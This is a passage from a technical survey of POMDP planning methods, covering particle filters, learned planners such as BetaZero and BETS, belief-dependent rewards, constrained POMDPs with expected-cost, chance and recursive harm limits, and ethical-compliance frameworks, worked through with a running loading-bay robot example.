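Continuous observations cause a different problem, because no two simulations receive the same reading. Each history then contains a single simulated state, and below it in the search tree the planner plans as if the agent knew the state. POMCPOW, from Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2018), adds a new observation branch only while the number of branches is at most kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits and k and α are settings. Otherwise it reuses an existing branch and weights the states there by how likely each is to produce that branch's reading.

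### Beliefs made of particles

All these online planners represent a belief by a collection of sampled states, or particles. A particle filter updates the collection by moving each particle through the transition function and multiplying its weight by the probability of the observation. When most weights have become small, the filter draws a new collection in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the robot starts with 100 particles, 20 "occupied" and 80 "empty". After two "empty" reports, the particles' weights give the correct probability that a person is in the bay, 0.0077. If the filter then draws 100 new particles, there is a 46 percent chance that none of them is "occupied". If that happens, no later update can create an "occupied" particle, because nobody arrives in this model. The robot will then believe that the bay is empty however many times its camera reports "occupied". This is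 called impoverishment.

The same arithmetic applies to the search tree. If each simulated entry has a 0.0077 probability of collision, there is a 46 percent chance that none of 100 entries will end in one. If none do, the planner would value entering at exactly 10, whether the penalty for a collision was 100 or a million.

Lim, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, prove that enough particles make such errors unlikely. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, restate the bound at the centre of the proof. Suppose a planner draws N particles from one distribution and reweights them to estimate the average of a quantity f under another. Let F be the largest absolute value of f, and let d be the largest ratio between the probabilities that the second and the first distribution give to a state. Then the error is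 at most λ with probability at least

1 − 3 exp(−N t²), where t = λ/(F d) − 1/√N

provided that t is positive. For the value of entering after one "empty" report, F is 100 and d is 0.85/0.71, or about 1.2. The bound then guarantees an error of at most 5, with 95 percent probability, from about 5,240 particles. A few dozen would usually do, because the bound allows for the worst case.

The result is appealing because this formula does not include the number of states. But the ratio d tends to grow with the size of the problem. Suppose twenty independent bays each produce one report, and 14 reports are "empty" and 6 are "occupied", which is about the usual mix. The ratios for the separate bays multiply, so d is about 7,900. N has to grow with the square of d, which means more than 40 million times as many particles.

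For independent bays, this is unnecessary, because the robot can store 20 probabilities and update each one exactly by Bayes' rule. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to part of the state. In its simulated task, a robot searches an unfamiliar building for victims while making a map and working out its own position. The particles represent only the robot's path and a record of visited places. Each particle also carries a formula-based belief about everything else, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each landmark's location and a single probability that a victim is there.

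The planner also replaces random draws with averages wherever it can. For a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average reward is (1 − p) R(0) + p R(1). At the loading bay, this is 10 − 110p, which gives −12 at p = 0.2 with no sampling error.

An ordinary filter with 10,000 particles estimated position and the map less accurately than the combined filter with 10. POMCPOW needed 1,500 simulations per decision to match the reward that the new planner got with 100. Each simulation of the new planner takes longer, but it also got more reward in similar computing time. Lee and colleagues ran an intermediate version that used the combined filter but made random draws during planning. It needed 500 simulations to do slightly better than the new planner with 100, so the better belief accounts for only part of the gain.

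The method depends on formulas for the update and the averages. Lee and colleagues point out that it does not suit maps made of grid cells, because one sensor beam passes through many cells and its reading depends on all of them jointly. Their experiment also assumes that the robot always knows which landmark it is observing.

### Learned values and learned beliefs

A tree search can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so it relies on estimates of what happens afterwards. DESPOT and POMCPOW get these estimates from bounds or rollouts that a designer often has to tailor to the problem. BetaZero, the planner of Moss and colleagues, learns its estimates, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. Each node in its search tree represents a belief. BetaZero uses one neural network to suggest which actions to try and another to estimate the value of each newly added belief, replacing the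 rollout. After each batch of simulated episodes, it trains the networks to predict the action choices of its own search and the rewards that followed.

Moss and colleagues tested BetaZero on RockSample(20,20), in which a rover on a 20 × 20 grid uses a noisy sensor to find out which of 20 rocks are worth sampling. BetaZero scored 13.1 on average, while POMCPOW scored 10.2 with hand-designed guidance and 4.0 without it. BetaZero's trained action network scored only 2.0 without search. Training took about two hours.

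The networks cannot take a whole set of particles as input, so BetaZero gives them the mean and standard deviation of each state variable. *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, whose planner is called BETS, argues that this summary is too crude, for the reason illustrated earlier by the paper's example of two linked cells. BETS stores a learned vector, or embedding, at each node of the tree. To update the vector, BETS generates particles from it with one network, moves and weights them with the known model, and turns the weighted set into the next vector with a second network. Each update generates fresh particles, so the losses from repeated resampling do not build up.

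The paper compares average discounted rewards on three kinds of task. The number after LightDark is the distance to the place where a robot can see its position clearly. PocMan is Pac-Man with hidden ghosts.

| Task | BETS | BetaZero | AdaOPS | DESPOT | POMCPOW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RockSample(15,15) | 20.78 | 19.79 | 21.45 | 19.45 | 11.45 |
| RockSample(20,20) | 14.97 | 11.30 | 10.77 | 0.28 | 4.33 |
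| LightDark(5) | 3.61 | 3.76 | 3.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| LightDark(10) | 13.01 | 14.43 | 3.18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| PocMan, medium maze | 78.08 | 40.87 | not run | 54.20 | 36.34 |
| PocMan, large maze | 78.95 | 69.87 | not run | 60.49 | 39.91 |

AdaOPS (Wu and colleagues, 2021) is related to DESPOT. It does best on the smaller RockSample problem, where it can compute good bounds. On the larger one, those bounds take too long to compute, so AdaOPS and DESPOT use a fixed upper bound instead. POMCPOW also runs without its hand-designed guidance on the larger problem, and scores 4.33. Moss and colleagues report 10.2 for it with guidance, which is a fairer figure but still well below the score for BETS.

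BETS gains most where many hidden variables matter at once. In LightDark, the hidden state is a single position, and a mean and a standard deviation are nearly enough to describe a belief about it. BetaZero does as well as BETS there, or better. BETS also needs separate training for each task, on a simulator that reveals the hidden state, while AdaOPS, DESPOT and POMCPOW need no training.

### Long plans

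Liang and colleagues observe that existing online planners tend to do poorly when an agent has to plan more than about 15 steps ahead. One remedy is to plan with macro-actions, which are sequences of actions such as "drive to the doorway". Their planner, ROP-RAS3, creates macro-actions during the search. It draws a possible current state from the belief, picks a target such as the goal or a place where the agent can observe well, and uses a very fast motion planner to find a path from the state to the target. Such motion planners ignore uncertainty, but they can find tens of thousands of paths per second.

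Comparing every macro-action at every belief would take too long, so ROP-RAS3 changes the objective. It starts from a reference policy π̄, which here proposes the macro-actions, and penalises the agent for departing from it. The best value then has a formula with no maximum in it:

V(b) = (1/η) log Σₐ π̄(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a))

Here Q(b, a) is the value of taking action a at belief b and acting well afterwards, and η sets the weight of reward relative to the penalty. The planner can estimate the sum by sampling actions from π̄. The corresponding policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π̄(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a)).

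This policy is not optimal for the original problem. The loading bay with two looks gives a rough illustration. Looking is worth 3.62, the detour 0 and entering −12. If the reference policy chose each equally often and η were 0.2, the robot would look 65 percent of the time, take the detour 32 percent and drive in without looking 3 percent. A larger η or a better reference policy would make driving in without looking rarer.

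Liang and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each of seven tasks. In a maze that takes at least 100 steps, ROP-RAS3 reached the goal in 90 percent of runs, while POMCP never reached it, even with the same macro-actions. In the hardest task, a robot arm must clear obstacles from a shelf, fetch a can from the back and place it elsewhere, which takes at least 300 steps even without uncertainty. ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for POMCP with the same macro-actions.

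Much of the 70 percent success rate depends on the designers' rule for choosing targets, which sends the robot towards informative places more often when its belief is uncertain. With targets chosen regardless of the belief, success fell to 23 percent, even with three times as many simulations. The designers therefore supply part of the knowledge about when to seek information.

### Gaussian beliefs and the most likely observation

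For a robot that is unsure of its position, a Gaussian belief is often adequate. It consists of a mean and a covariance, which describes the spread. In one dimension, if the spread is σ and the robot takes a reading with noise w, the new spread σ′ satisfies

1/σ′² = 1/σ² + 1/w²

The reading does not appear in this equation, so a robot can calculate its new spread before taking a reading. If its current spread is 2 metres, a reading in a dark area, with noise of 4 metres, will reduce the spread to 1.79 metres. A reading in a lit area, with noise of 0.5 metres, will reduce it to 0.49 metres. Only the new mean depends on the value of the reading.

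Platt, Tedrake and colleagues (2010), in *Belief Space Planning Assuming Maximum Likelihood Observations*, remove that last element of chance:

1. Assume that every future observation will be the most likely one. The mean then moves exactly as the robot's own actions predict, and the covariance changes by a known amount.
2. Treat the mean and covariance together as the position of an ordinary, predictable system.
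3. Use standard trajectory optimisation to find actions that bring the mean to the goal and keep the covariance small, at the lowest cost.
4. Carry out the plan while updating the belief with real observations, and plan again if it strays too far from the predicted path.

In their light-dark example, the robot first moves away from its goal to a well-lit area, finds out where it is, and then returns. The method works well here because the robot gets the same amount of information whichever reading arrives. It works badly when the useful observation is unlikely. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to stack blocks in order of colour, when only one of each block's six sides is coloured. A look has a one-in-six chance of finding the colour. A planner that assumes the most likely result every time never expects to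 find any colour, so it cannot form a plan that completes the task.

### What shortcuts lose at the loading bay

There are several ways to turn a POMDP into an easier problem, one of which is to assume that the robot will receive the most likely observation. The crudest is to act as if the most likely state were the true one. If the probability that a person is present is 0.2, the most likely state is "empty", so the robot drives in without looking and has a one-in-five chance of driving at a person.

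QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995), uses the whole belief but assumes that the agent will know the state after its next action. It first solves the problem as if the agent could always see the state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. It then chooses the action with the highest average value under the belief, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a). At the loading bay, a robot that will know the state after one look earns 10 − 1 = 9 if the bay is empty and −1 if it is occupied. QMDP therefore estimates the value of looking as 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.

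Now give the robot a further action, a blind wait, which also reduces its reward by 1 but tells it nothing. QMDP assigns this the same value of 7, since it assumes that the robot will know the state afterwards in either case. With no limit on looks and no discounting, the methods assign these values at the start:

| Method | Enter | Detour | Look | Blind wait | What the robot actually earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
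| Exact planning | −12 | 0 | 4.47 | 3.47 | 4.47 |
| Most likely state | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −12 |
| QMDP | −12 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4.27, if it always prefers looking in a tie |
| Most likely observation | −12 | 0 | 7.15 | 6.15 | 4.15 |

The last two methods greatly overestimate the value of looking, but the robot loses little by following them. When it plans by assuming the most likely observation, it expects two "empty" reports and then a safe entry. After an alarm, it gives up too early because it expects a second alarm and so assigns no value to checking. With QMDP, it sometimes looks once more than it should before taking the detour.

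However, QMDP's good result depends on how much waiting reduces the reward. If waiting reduced it by only 0.5, QMDP would assign waiting a value of 7.5 and rank it above looking. The robot's belief would still be 0.2 after waiting, so it would keep waiting outside the bay forever, losing 0.5 at every step.

QMDP is more suitable when information arrives whatever the agent does. Phiquepal and Toussaint use its assumption for a simulated car that drives past pedestrians who may step into the road, and whose intentions soon become clear. Ten times a second, their planner computes a trajectory tree. The trunk covers the next second, when it is still uncertain who will cross. After that, the tree has a separate branch for each possibility, and the planner assumes that the true one will be known.

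They compared the tree planner with one that prepares to stop for every pedestrian whose intention is unclear, and with an ideal planner that knows in advance who will cross. The cost measures hard acceleration and departures from the desired speed. In half an hour of simulated driving, with 20 pedestrians per kilometre and a 5 percent chance that each would cross, the tree planner had an average cost of 30.8, the cautious planner 65.9 and the ideal one 15.5. Their average speeds were 10.7, 7.8 and 12.6 metres per second. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre and a 25 percent chance of crossing, the costs were much closer (115.7, 127.6 and 115.2) because someone was usually about to cross. Phiquepal and Toussaint did not compare the tree planner with a solver that plans to gather information, so these figures do not measure how much the QMDP assumption itself worsens performance.

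The planner uses probabilities only to weight the branches in its objective function. The car must be able to stop in time on every branch, however unlikely. The latest point at which it may brake is therefore the same whether a pedestrian has a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance of crossing.

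## How can a goal or a limit be set on beliefs?

The rewards so far have depended only on the state and the action. The robot loses 100 for driving into an occupied bay, whatever it believed at the time. A designer may also want to set goals or limits on the belief itself, such as rewarding the robot for knowing whether the bay is empty, or forbidding it from driving in while it is too unsure.

### Rewards for certainty

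Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), allow the reward to be any function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action, and call the result a ρPOMDP. The ordinary expected reward, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), is the special case in which ρ is linear in b. To reward certainty, they suggest negative entropy:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Here |S| is the number of states. The reward is 0 when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain. At the loading bay, it ranges from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 0 or p = 1, and the robot's initial belief of p = 0.2 gives 0.278. An "empty" report raises the reward to 0.747. An "occupied" report lowers it to 0.022, because it moves p from 0.2 to 0.586, which is closer to 0.5. On average, the first look raises the reward by 0.259.

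A reward for certainty can lead to different behaviour from a reward for results. Negative entropy is 1 whether the robot is certain that the bay is empty or certain that it is occupied, while the delivery task is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. After an "occupied" report, another look would raise negative entropy by 0.380 on average, more than the first look did. But that look has no value for the delivery if it is the robot's last.

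Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means, so a well-defined problem should reward only what the agent does with it. Medical diagnosis can fit this view, because the reward can be for a correct final diagnosis. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. In surveillance or exploration, for example, nobody may know beforehand what the agent will find or how to respond. They also point out that an agent can locate a hidden object without seeing it, by ruling out every other place. A reward based on the current state and action cannot measure this success.

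Barenboim and Indelman (2022), in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, combine the two kinds of reward in a weighted sum of the expected state reward and the entropy. Too much weight on entropy can make an agent gather information that does not help its task. Suppose the designer adds w times the negative entropy of the robot's final belief to its delivery reward. If w is more than about 2.6, the robot will use its last look after an "occupied" report, although looking reduces its reward by 1 and cannot improve the delivery.

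Entropy is also slow to estimate from particles, because the time needed grows with the square of the number of particles. Barenboim and Indelman save time by merging K observations into one when they calculate the reward. This overestimates the expected entropy by at most log K. Their planner uses this bound to decide when to undo some of the merging, so it chooses the same action as it would without merging.

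### When convexity survives

A convex value function guarantees that an observation with no penalty never lowers the expected value. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function remains convex if the belief-dependent reward ρ is convex, as negative entropy is.

However, negative entropy is a smooth curve, and *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) notes that representing it exactly would take infinitely many vectors. Planners therefore approximate it with tangents. The tangent at p = 0.2 is 0.678(1 − p) − 1.322p, which corresponds to the alpha vector (0.678, −1.322). It is exact at p = 0.2 but gives 0.678 instead of 1 when the robot is certain that the bay is empty. Adding more tangents reduces the error, and Araya-López and colleagues bound the remaining error, even though the slope of negative entropy is infinite at p = 0 and p = 1.

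Another way to reward certainty is to let the robot guess whether the bay is occupied and give it a reward of 1 if it is right. Its expected reward is then the larger of p and 1 − p, whose graph is made of two straight lines. *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* (Fehr, Buffet and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that any convex belief reward made of finitely many linear pieces can be rewritten in a similar form using ordinary rewards.

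Some natural goals are not convex. Fehr and colleagues give the example of a museum system that earns a reward for each visitor it locates with enough certainty. Suppose the loading bay robot earns 1 if it is at least 75 percent sure of the state. At the start it is 80 percent sure that the bay is empty, so it earns 1. If it looks, there is a 0.29 chance that an "occupied" report will leave it only 59 percent sure, so its expected reward falls to 0.71 even though looking carries no penalty. Rewards for protecting privacy, which encourage uncertainty, are usually not convex either.

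*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) uses tree search, which can still handle belief rewards of any shape, including the museum threshold. Fehr and colleagues instead replace convexity with a weaker property, Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if its values at any two beliefs differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them, so a planner can use the value at one belief to bound the values nearby. They prove that if the reward has this property, the value function also has it over any fixed number of steps. However, when γ is 0.5 or more, as in most applications, where it is close to 1, their constant grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

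*POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) removes this restriction. The difficulty is that the Bellman equation multiplies the value of each new belief by the probability of reaching it. Molloy extends the value function to beliefs that do not add up to 1, so that doubling a belief doubles its value. The probability can then move inside the function and cancel the denominator in Bayes' rule, much as it does in the proof for alpha vectors. The value function's Lipschitz constant is then at most K/(1 − γ), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the reward when the reward is extended in the same way.

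Molloy tests the result on a robot that moves around a 3 × 3 grid and sees only whether its current square is black or white, with γ = 0.95. When the reward favoured knowing the robot's column, the column with the highest probability in its belief was correct in 98.8 of 100 steps on average. When the reward favoured not knowing, the figure was 37.2, close to what guessing would give, and with random moves it was 83.8. He has not yet proved that his planner's upper and lower bounds stay valid throughout the search.

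### Goals as regions of belief space

A goal can also be a region of belief space that the agent should reach, such as "the probability that a person is present is below 0.05". At the loading bay, the chance of reaching this region is 0.71 with one look and about 0.84 with no limit on looks. It stays below 1 because the bay may be occupied.

Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, combine such conditions into ordered tasks, such as "first locate the target with 90 percent confidence, then become confident that the landing site is clear". Each condition is a linear inequality on the belief. Their method has three steps:

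1. Translate the task into a finite automaton, a small machine that records which parts the agent has completed.
2. Pair each belief with a state of the automaton. The pair contains everything the agent needs to remember.
3. Give a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for everything else. The value of a policy is then its probability of success.

The value function is no longer convex or piecewise linear, so the paper uses Monte Carlo tree search and proves that it converges in probability to an optimal policy. The paper demonstrates the method on a drone that has to locate a ground target with an imperfect sensor.

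### Limits on harm

With a penalty of 100 for a collision, enough reward can always make up for some risk. A designer who wants to cap the risk can take harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In the rest of this section, entering the bay always earns 10, and the robot may look at most once. The reward is still −1 for looking and 0 for the detour. Harm means driving in when a person is there, and each such event counts as 1.

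Entering without looking earns 10, with a harm probability of 0.2. Looking and entering only if the report is "empty" earns −1 + 0.71 × 10 = 6.1, with a harm probability of 0.03. The detour earns 0 and causes no harm.

Suppose the expected harm must not exceed 0.05. Looking first has an expected harm of 0.03, so the robot can sometimes enter blind and stay within the limit. Always entering blind would add 0.17 to the expected harm. The best policy therefore enters blind with probability 0.02/0.17, or about 12 percent, and otherwise looks first. Its value is 6.1 + 0.118 × 3.9 = 6.56.

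A POMDP with this kind of limit is called a constrained POMDP. Unlike an ordinary POMDP, it can require a randomised policy. In this example, only a randomised policy can earn more than 6.1 within the limit.

### Optimising over a distribution of beliefs

The same answer comes from a linear programme, which is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the values of the occupancy measure x(b, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a at belief b:

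x(b, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(bₜ = b, aₜ = a) ]

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Let c(b, a) be the expected harm of action a at belief b, so that c(b, enter) = p. The programme is:

- **Maximise** Σ x(b, a) r(b, a), summed over all beliefs and actions,
- **subject to** Σₐ x(b′, a) = 1(b′ = b₀) + γ Σ x(b, a) Pr(b′ | b, a) for every belief b′,
- Σ x(b, a) c(b, a) ≤ d, where d is the limit on harm,
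- and x(b, a) ≥ 0.

The second line lets the agent act at a belief only as often as it starts or arrives there. Each solution gives a policy that takes action a at belief b with probability x(b, a) divided by the sum of x(b, ·) over all actions. When γ is below 1, multiplying x by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution over beliefs and actions, so solving the programme means finding the best such distribution. Planners that apply ethical theories to known states use the same measure with states in place of beliefs.

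At the loading bay, with γ = 1, the solution is:

| Probability of a person | Action | x | Contribution to reward | Contribution to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | enter | 0.118 | 1.18 | 0.0235 |
| 0.2 | look | 0.882 | −0.88 | 0 |
| 0.042 | enter | 0.626 | 6.26 | 0.0265 |
| 0.586 | detour | 0.256 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.56 | 0.05 |

This example needs only three beliefs. In general, belief space is continuous, so x has infinitely many values and there is a constraint for every possible belief. A computer can solve only a finite approximation.

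*Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart and colleagues, 2015) keeps a fixed set of beliefs and approximates every other belief as a mixture of them. Suppose the set is 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The belief 0.042 then becomes a 58 percent chance of holding belief 0 and a 42 percent chance of holding belief 0.1. The mixture averages to 0.042, but the programme treats the robot as if it could tell the two cases apart. It therefore allows the plan "look, and enter only at belief 0", which appears to earn 3.1 with no harm. No real policy can do this, because the robot's belief after "empty" is always 0.042. A finer set of beliefs reduces the error.

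Another approximation limits the agent's memory. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states, each of which specifies an action and, for every observation, the next memory state. The reward and harm of a given controller can be found by solving a finite set of linear equations, but finding the best controller is a nonlinear problem. Column generation, which Walraven and Spaan applied to constrained POMDPs in 2018, avoids that problem by working with a list of complete policies. A small linear programme finds the best mixture of the policies on the list, and a POMDP solver then looks for another policy that would improve the mixture.

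To do this, the solver needs a penalty for harm, which comes from the linear programme. At the loading bay, the penalty is 3.9/0.17, or about 22.9. If a collision reduced the reward by exactly this much, entering blind and looking first would be equally good. At any lower penalty the solver would enter blind, with harm 0.2, and at a slightly higher one it would look first, with harm 0.03. Harm of exactly 0.05 therefore requires a mixture of the two.

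Many online planners also search for this penalty by trying a value, planning with it and then adjusting it. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, warn that such methods are guaranteed to meet the limit only after the search converges, which may take infinitely long. For example, if the planner has to stop early with a penalty of 20, it will drive in blind.

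### Three kinds of limit

Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that an expected-cost limit averages twice, first over the states possible under each belief and then over the beliefs the agent may come to hold. A low risk at one belief can therefore offset a high risk at another.

A per-belief limit leaves out the second average. If it forbids entering whenever p is above 0.05, the robot may enter at 0.042 but not at 0.2 or 0.586. The best policy is then to look and enter only after "empty", which earns 6.1.

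A chance constraint limits the probability that harm happens at any time during the task. The loading bay task can cause harm at most once, and any harm counts as 1, so the probability of harm equals the expected harm. A chance constraint of 0.05 therefore allows the same 12 percent of blind entries as an expected-cost limit.

| Limit of 0.05 on | Best policy | Value | Harm, seen from the start | Highest p at which the robot enters |
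| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| expected harm | enter blind 12 percent of the time, otherwise look first | 6.56 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| risk at each belief | look first | 6.1 | 0.03 | 0.042 |
| probability of any harm in the task | enter blind 12 percent of the time, otherwise look first | 6.56 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A per-belief limit can be much stricter than the other two. If it falls to 0.04, the robot is no longer allowed to enter even after an "empty" report, and the value drops from 6.1 to 0. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.04, the value drops only from 6.56 to 6.33.

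In longer tasks, however, a per-belief limit may allow far too much total risk. Suppose the robot passes through 20 separate bays and enters each one after a single "empty" report. Every entry meets a per-belief limit of 0.05, but the chance that at least one bay holds a person is 58 percent. A chance constraint rules this plan out, and so does an expected-cost limit of 0.05, since the expected number of collisions is about 0.85.

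The limits also differ when some harms are worse than others. An expected-cost limit treats a guaranteed cost of 1 the same as a 1 percent chance of a cost of 100. A chance constraint counts only whether harm happens, so it treats a scratch the same as a serious crash. Zhitnikov and Indelman also mention conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. It can limit how deep into an obstacle a robot is likely to go if it hits one.

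### Why an expected-cost limit can permit reckless acts

In 12 percent of runs, the best policy under the expected-cost limit drives without looking first, even though it could easily look and has a one-in-five chance of hitting a person. The limit allows this because it applies to the average over all runs, and the policy is more careful in the other 88 percent.

Ho, Becker and colleagues show in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this can happen without any randomising. In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A has a 50 percent chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. The expected cost must not exceed 5. The rover first receives a report about tunnel A that is right 80 percent of the time. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after the report "rocky" and 2 after "not rocky". The average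 is 5, so a rover that always takes tunnel A meets the limit. This is the optimal policy, with an expected reward of 12.

So after a "rocky" report, the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, even though a safer one is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

It also breaks Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever point the agent has reached. The rover cannot decide whether to enter tunnel A after "rocky" just by looking ahead from its current belief. It also has to know what it would have done after "not rocky". If the rover replans after the report, with the limit still at 5, it chooses the other tunnel, a change its original plan did not account for. In the experiments, replanning at each step reduced the average reward from 12.00 to 6.12. A rover that had planned for the tighter limit from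 the start could have earned 10.

### Recursive limits

Ho and colleagues respond by applying the limit at every history. Their recursively constrained POMDP gives the agent an allowance that starts at the limit d and shrinks whenever the agent takes a risk:

d₀ = d, dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − c(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

At every step, the expected future harm must be no more than the remaining allowance. At the loading bay, with d = 0.05, entering without a report has an expected harm of 0.2, so the robot may never do it. After an "empty" report it may enter, since the expected harm of 0.042 is within the allowance. The best value is again 6.1.

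In a longer task, this rule is stricter than a per-belief limit. Entering the first bay leaves an allowance of only 0.0077. If the robot then reaches a second bay where it may look twice, one "empty" report is no longer enough to permit entry. Two "empty" reports lower p to 0.0077, which just fits, but entering then leaves almost nothing for a third bay. The allowance depends on the risk at the time of acting, so learning later that the first bay was empty does not restore it.

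The belief and the remaining allowance together form a state with the Markov property. Ho and colleagues prove that, if any policy meets the recursive limit, some optimal policy never randomises, and that Bellman's principle holds again. Their planner, ARCS, searches over pairs of beliefs and allowances. If it finishes, its policy meets the limit and is within a chosen distance of the best. But it may never finish, because it sometimes has to search infinitely deep to confirm that a policy meets the limit.

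ARCS was compared with Walraven and Spaan's column-generation method, both with and without replanning. ARCS had no violations, meaning that the allowance did not fall below zero in any of its runs.

| Problem | Column generation: reward (violations) | With replanning: reward (violations) | ARCS: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cave example | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 |
| Tiger problem with a cost limit | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 |
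| RockSample(5,7) with a cost limit | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 |
| RockSample(7,8) with a cost limit | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 |
| Larger cave with three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 |

Column generation was not designed to meet the recursive limit, so its violations show how often the two rules give different results in practice. The lower rewards of ARCS are harder to interpret because some of the loss comes from the stricter rule and some from the planner, which is slower on larger problems. When Ho and colleagues loosened the limit until it had no effect in RockSample(5,7), ARCS reached a reward of 14.9 in five minutes, while SARSOP reached 23.9.

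### Enforcing limits during the search

An online planner can meet a per-belief limit by using a shield, a filter that rejects any action that is too dangerous at the current belief. But if the planner applies the shield only to its final choice, it still plans as though it could take forbidden actions later. For example, under a per-belief limit of 0.05, it might value the belief 0.586 at 10 because entering always earns 10, although at that belief the robot will have to take the detour and earn 0.

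Zhitnikov and Indelman build the limit into the search. When an action breaks the limit, their planner deletes it from the search tree. The planner also removes that action's rewards from the averages higher in the tree, so that they include only results from actions the robot may take. It checks the belief both before and after each observation. It can stop at any time and return an action that is safe according to the tree it has built so far. This guarantee covers only the futures in the tree, and a small tree may not include a rare danger. In their simulations, the planner chose much safer actions than a standard method even after a very short search, and it consistently found actions with a better expected reward.

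### Barriers in belief space

Searching a tree can be too slow for a robot that has to react many times a second. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) considers reach-avoid problems, in which a robot must reach a goal and stay out of unsafe areas with high probability. It uses three controllers. One steers the robot toward the goal as if its position were known, and the other two work on the belief.

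The safety controller uses a barrier function, which is positive when the belief is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. A simple example is 0.05 minus the probability that the robot is in an unsafe area. The robot may move towards the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer to avoid crossing it.

The information controller uses a Lyapunov function W, which measures how far the robot is from being certain enough and stays positive until it reaches that level of certainty. If the robot always has an action that lowers W by at least a fixed fraction on average, its uncertainty is guaranteed to approach the required level in the long run. If W falls by at least min(W, η) per step on average, the expected number of steps to reach that level is at most the starting value of W divided by η, rounded up. For a starting W of 10 and η = 0.5, the bound is 20 steps. Vahs and colleagues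 learn W by reinforcement learning and give conditions under which the learned function has these properties.

Earlier barrier methods limited the risk only at each moment, so the total risk could still add up over time, as it can with a per-belief limit across 20 bays. Vahs and colleagues extend the guarantee to a fixed period with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions. It scores each of k sample runs, for example by the worst error made during the run, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, a new run's score will be no higher than the one in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th lowest score. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs at least 19 runs.

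The three parts combine into a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time, even for beliefs with more than 10,000 dimensions. Vahs and colleagues report that the method was safer and succeeded more often than leading constrained POMDP solvers. They also tested it on a space-robotics platform, where the robot did not know its starting position and located itself by bumping into walls. The conformal guarantee requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the sample runs, so sample runs from a simulator with an unrealistically accurate sensor would not support it.

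## How do ethical frameworks written on states work?

In a constrained POMDP, a designer chooses a kind of harm and sets a numerical limit on it. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) starts from ethical theories and turns each one into a constraint on what an agent may do. The paper uses MDPs, so the loading bay robot in this example is again assumed to have perfect sensors.

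Their design, which they call an ethically compliant autonomous system, has three parts. The decision-making model D, here an MDP, describes the task and contains nothing about ethics. The ethical context E holds the data that an ethical theory needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle ρ is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral". The agent then solves

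maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true

An ethical framework consists of the ethical context and the principle. If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is "unrealizable". Svegliato and colleagues advise developers of such a system to reconsider its moral implications. The developers may then change the model or the ethical context if that is safe.

Following a principle can lower the value of the task. The price of morality, ψ, is the largest such loss in any state:

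ψ = maxₛ | V*ᵨ(s) − V*(s) |

Here V*ᵨ is the value of the best permitted policy and V* is the value of the best policy overall. Suppose that entering the loading bay earns 10 whether or not anyone is inside, and that a moral principle forbids driving at a person. The robot loses 10 when the bay is occupied and nothing when it is empty. The price is the largest loss in any state, which is 10, although the average loss is 2 because the bay is occupied 20 percent of the time. A follow-up paper by the same researchers explains that they use the maximum because an average could hide large losses in a few states.

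### From a principle to a constraint

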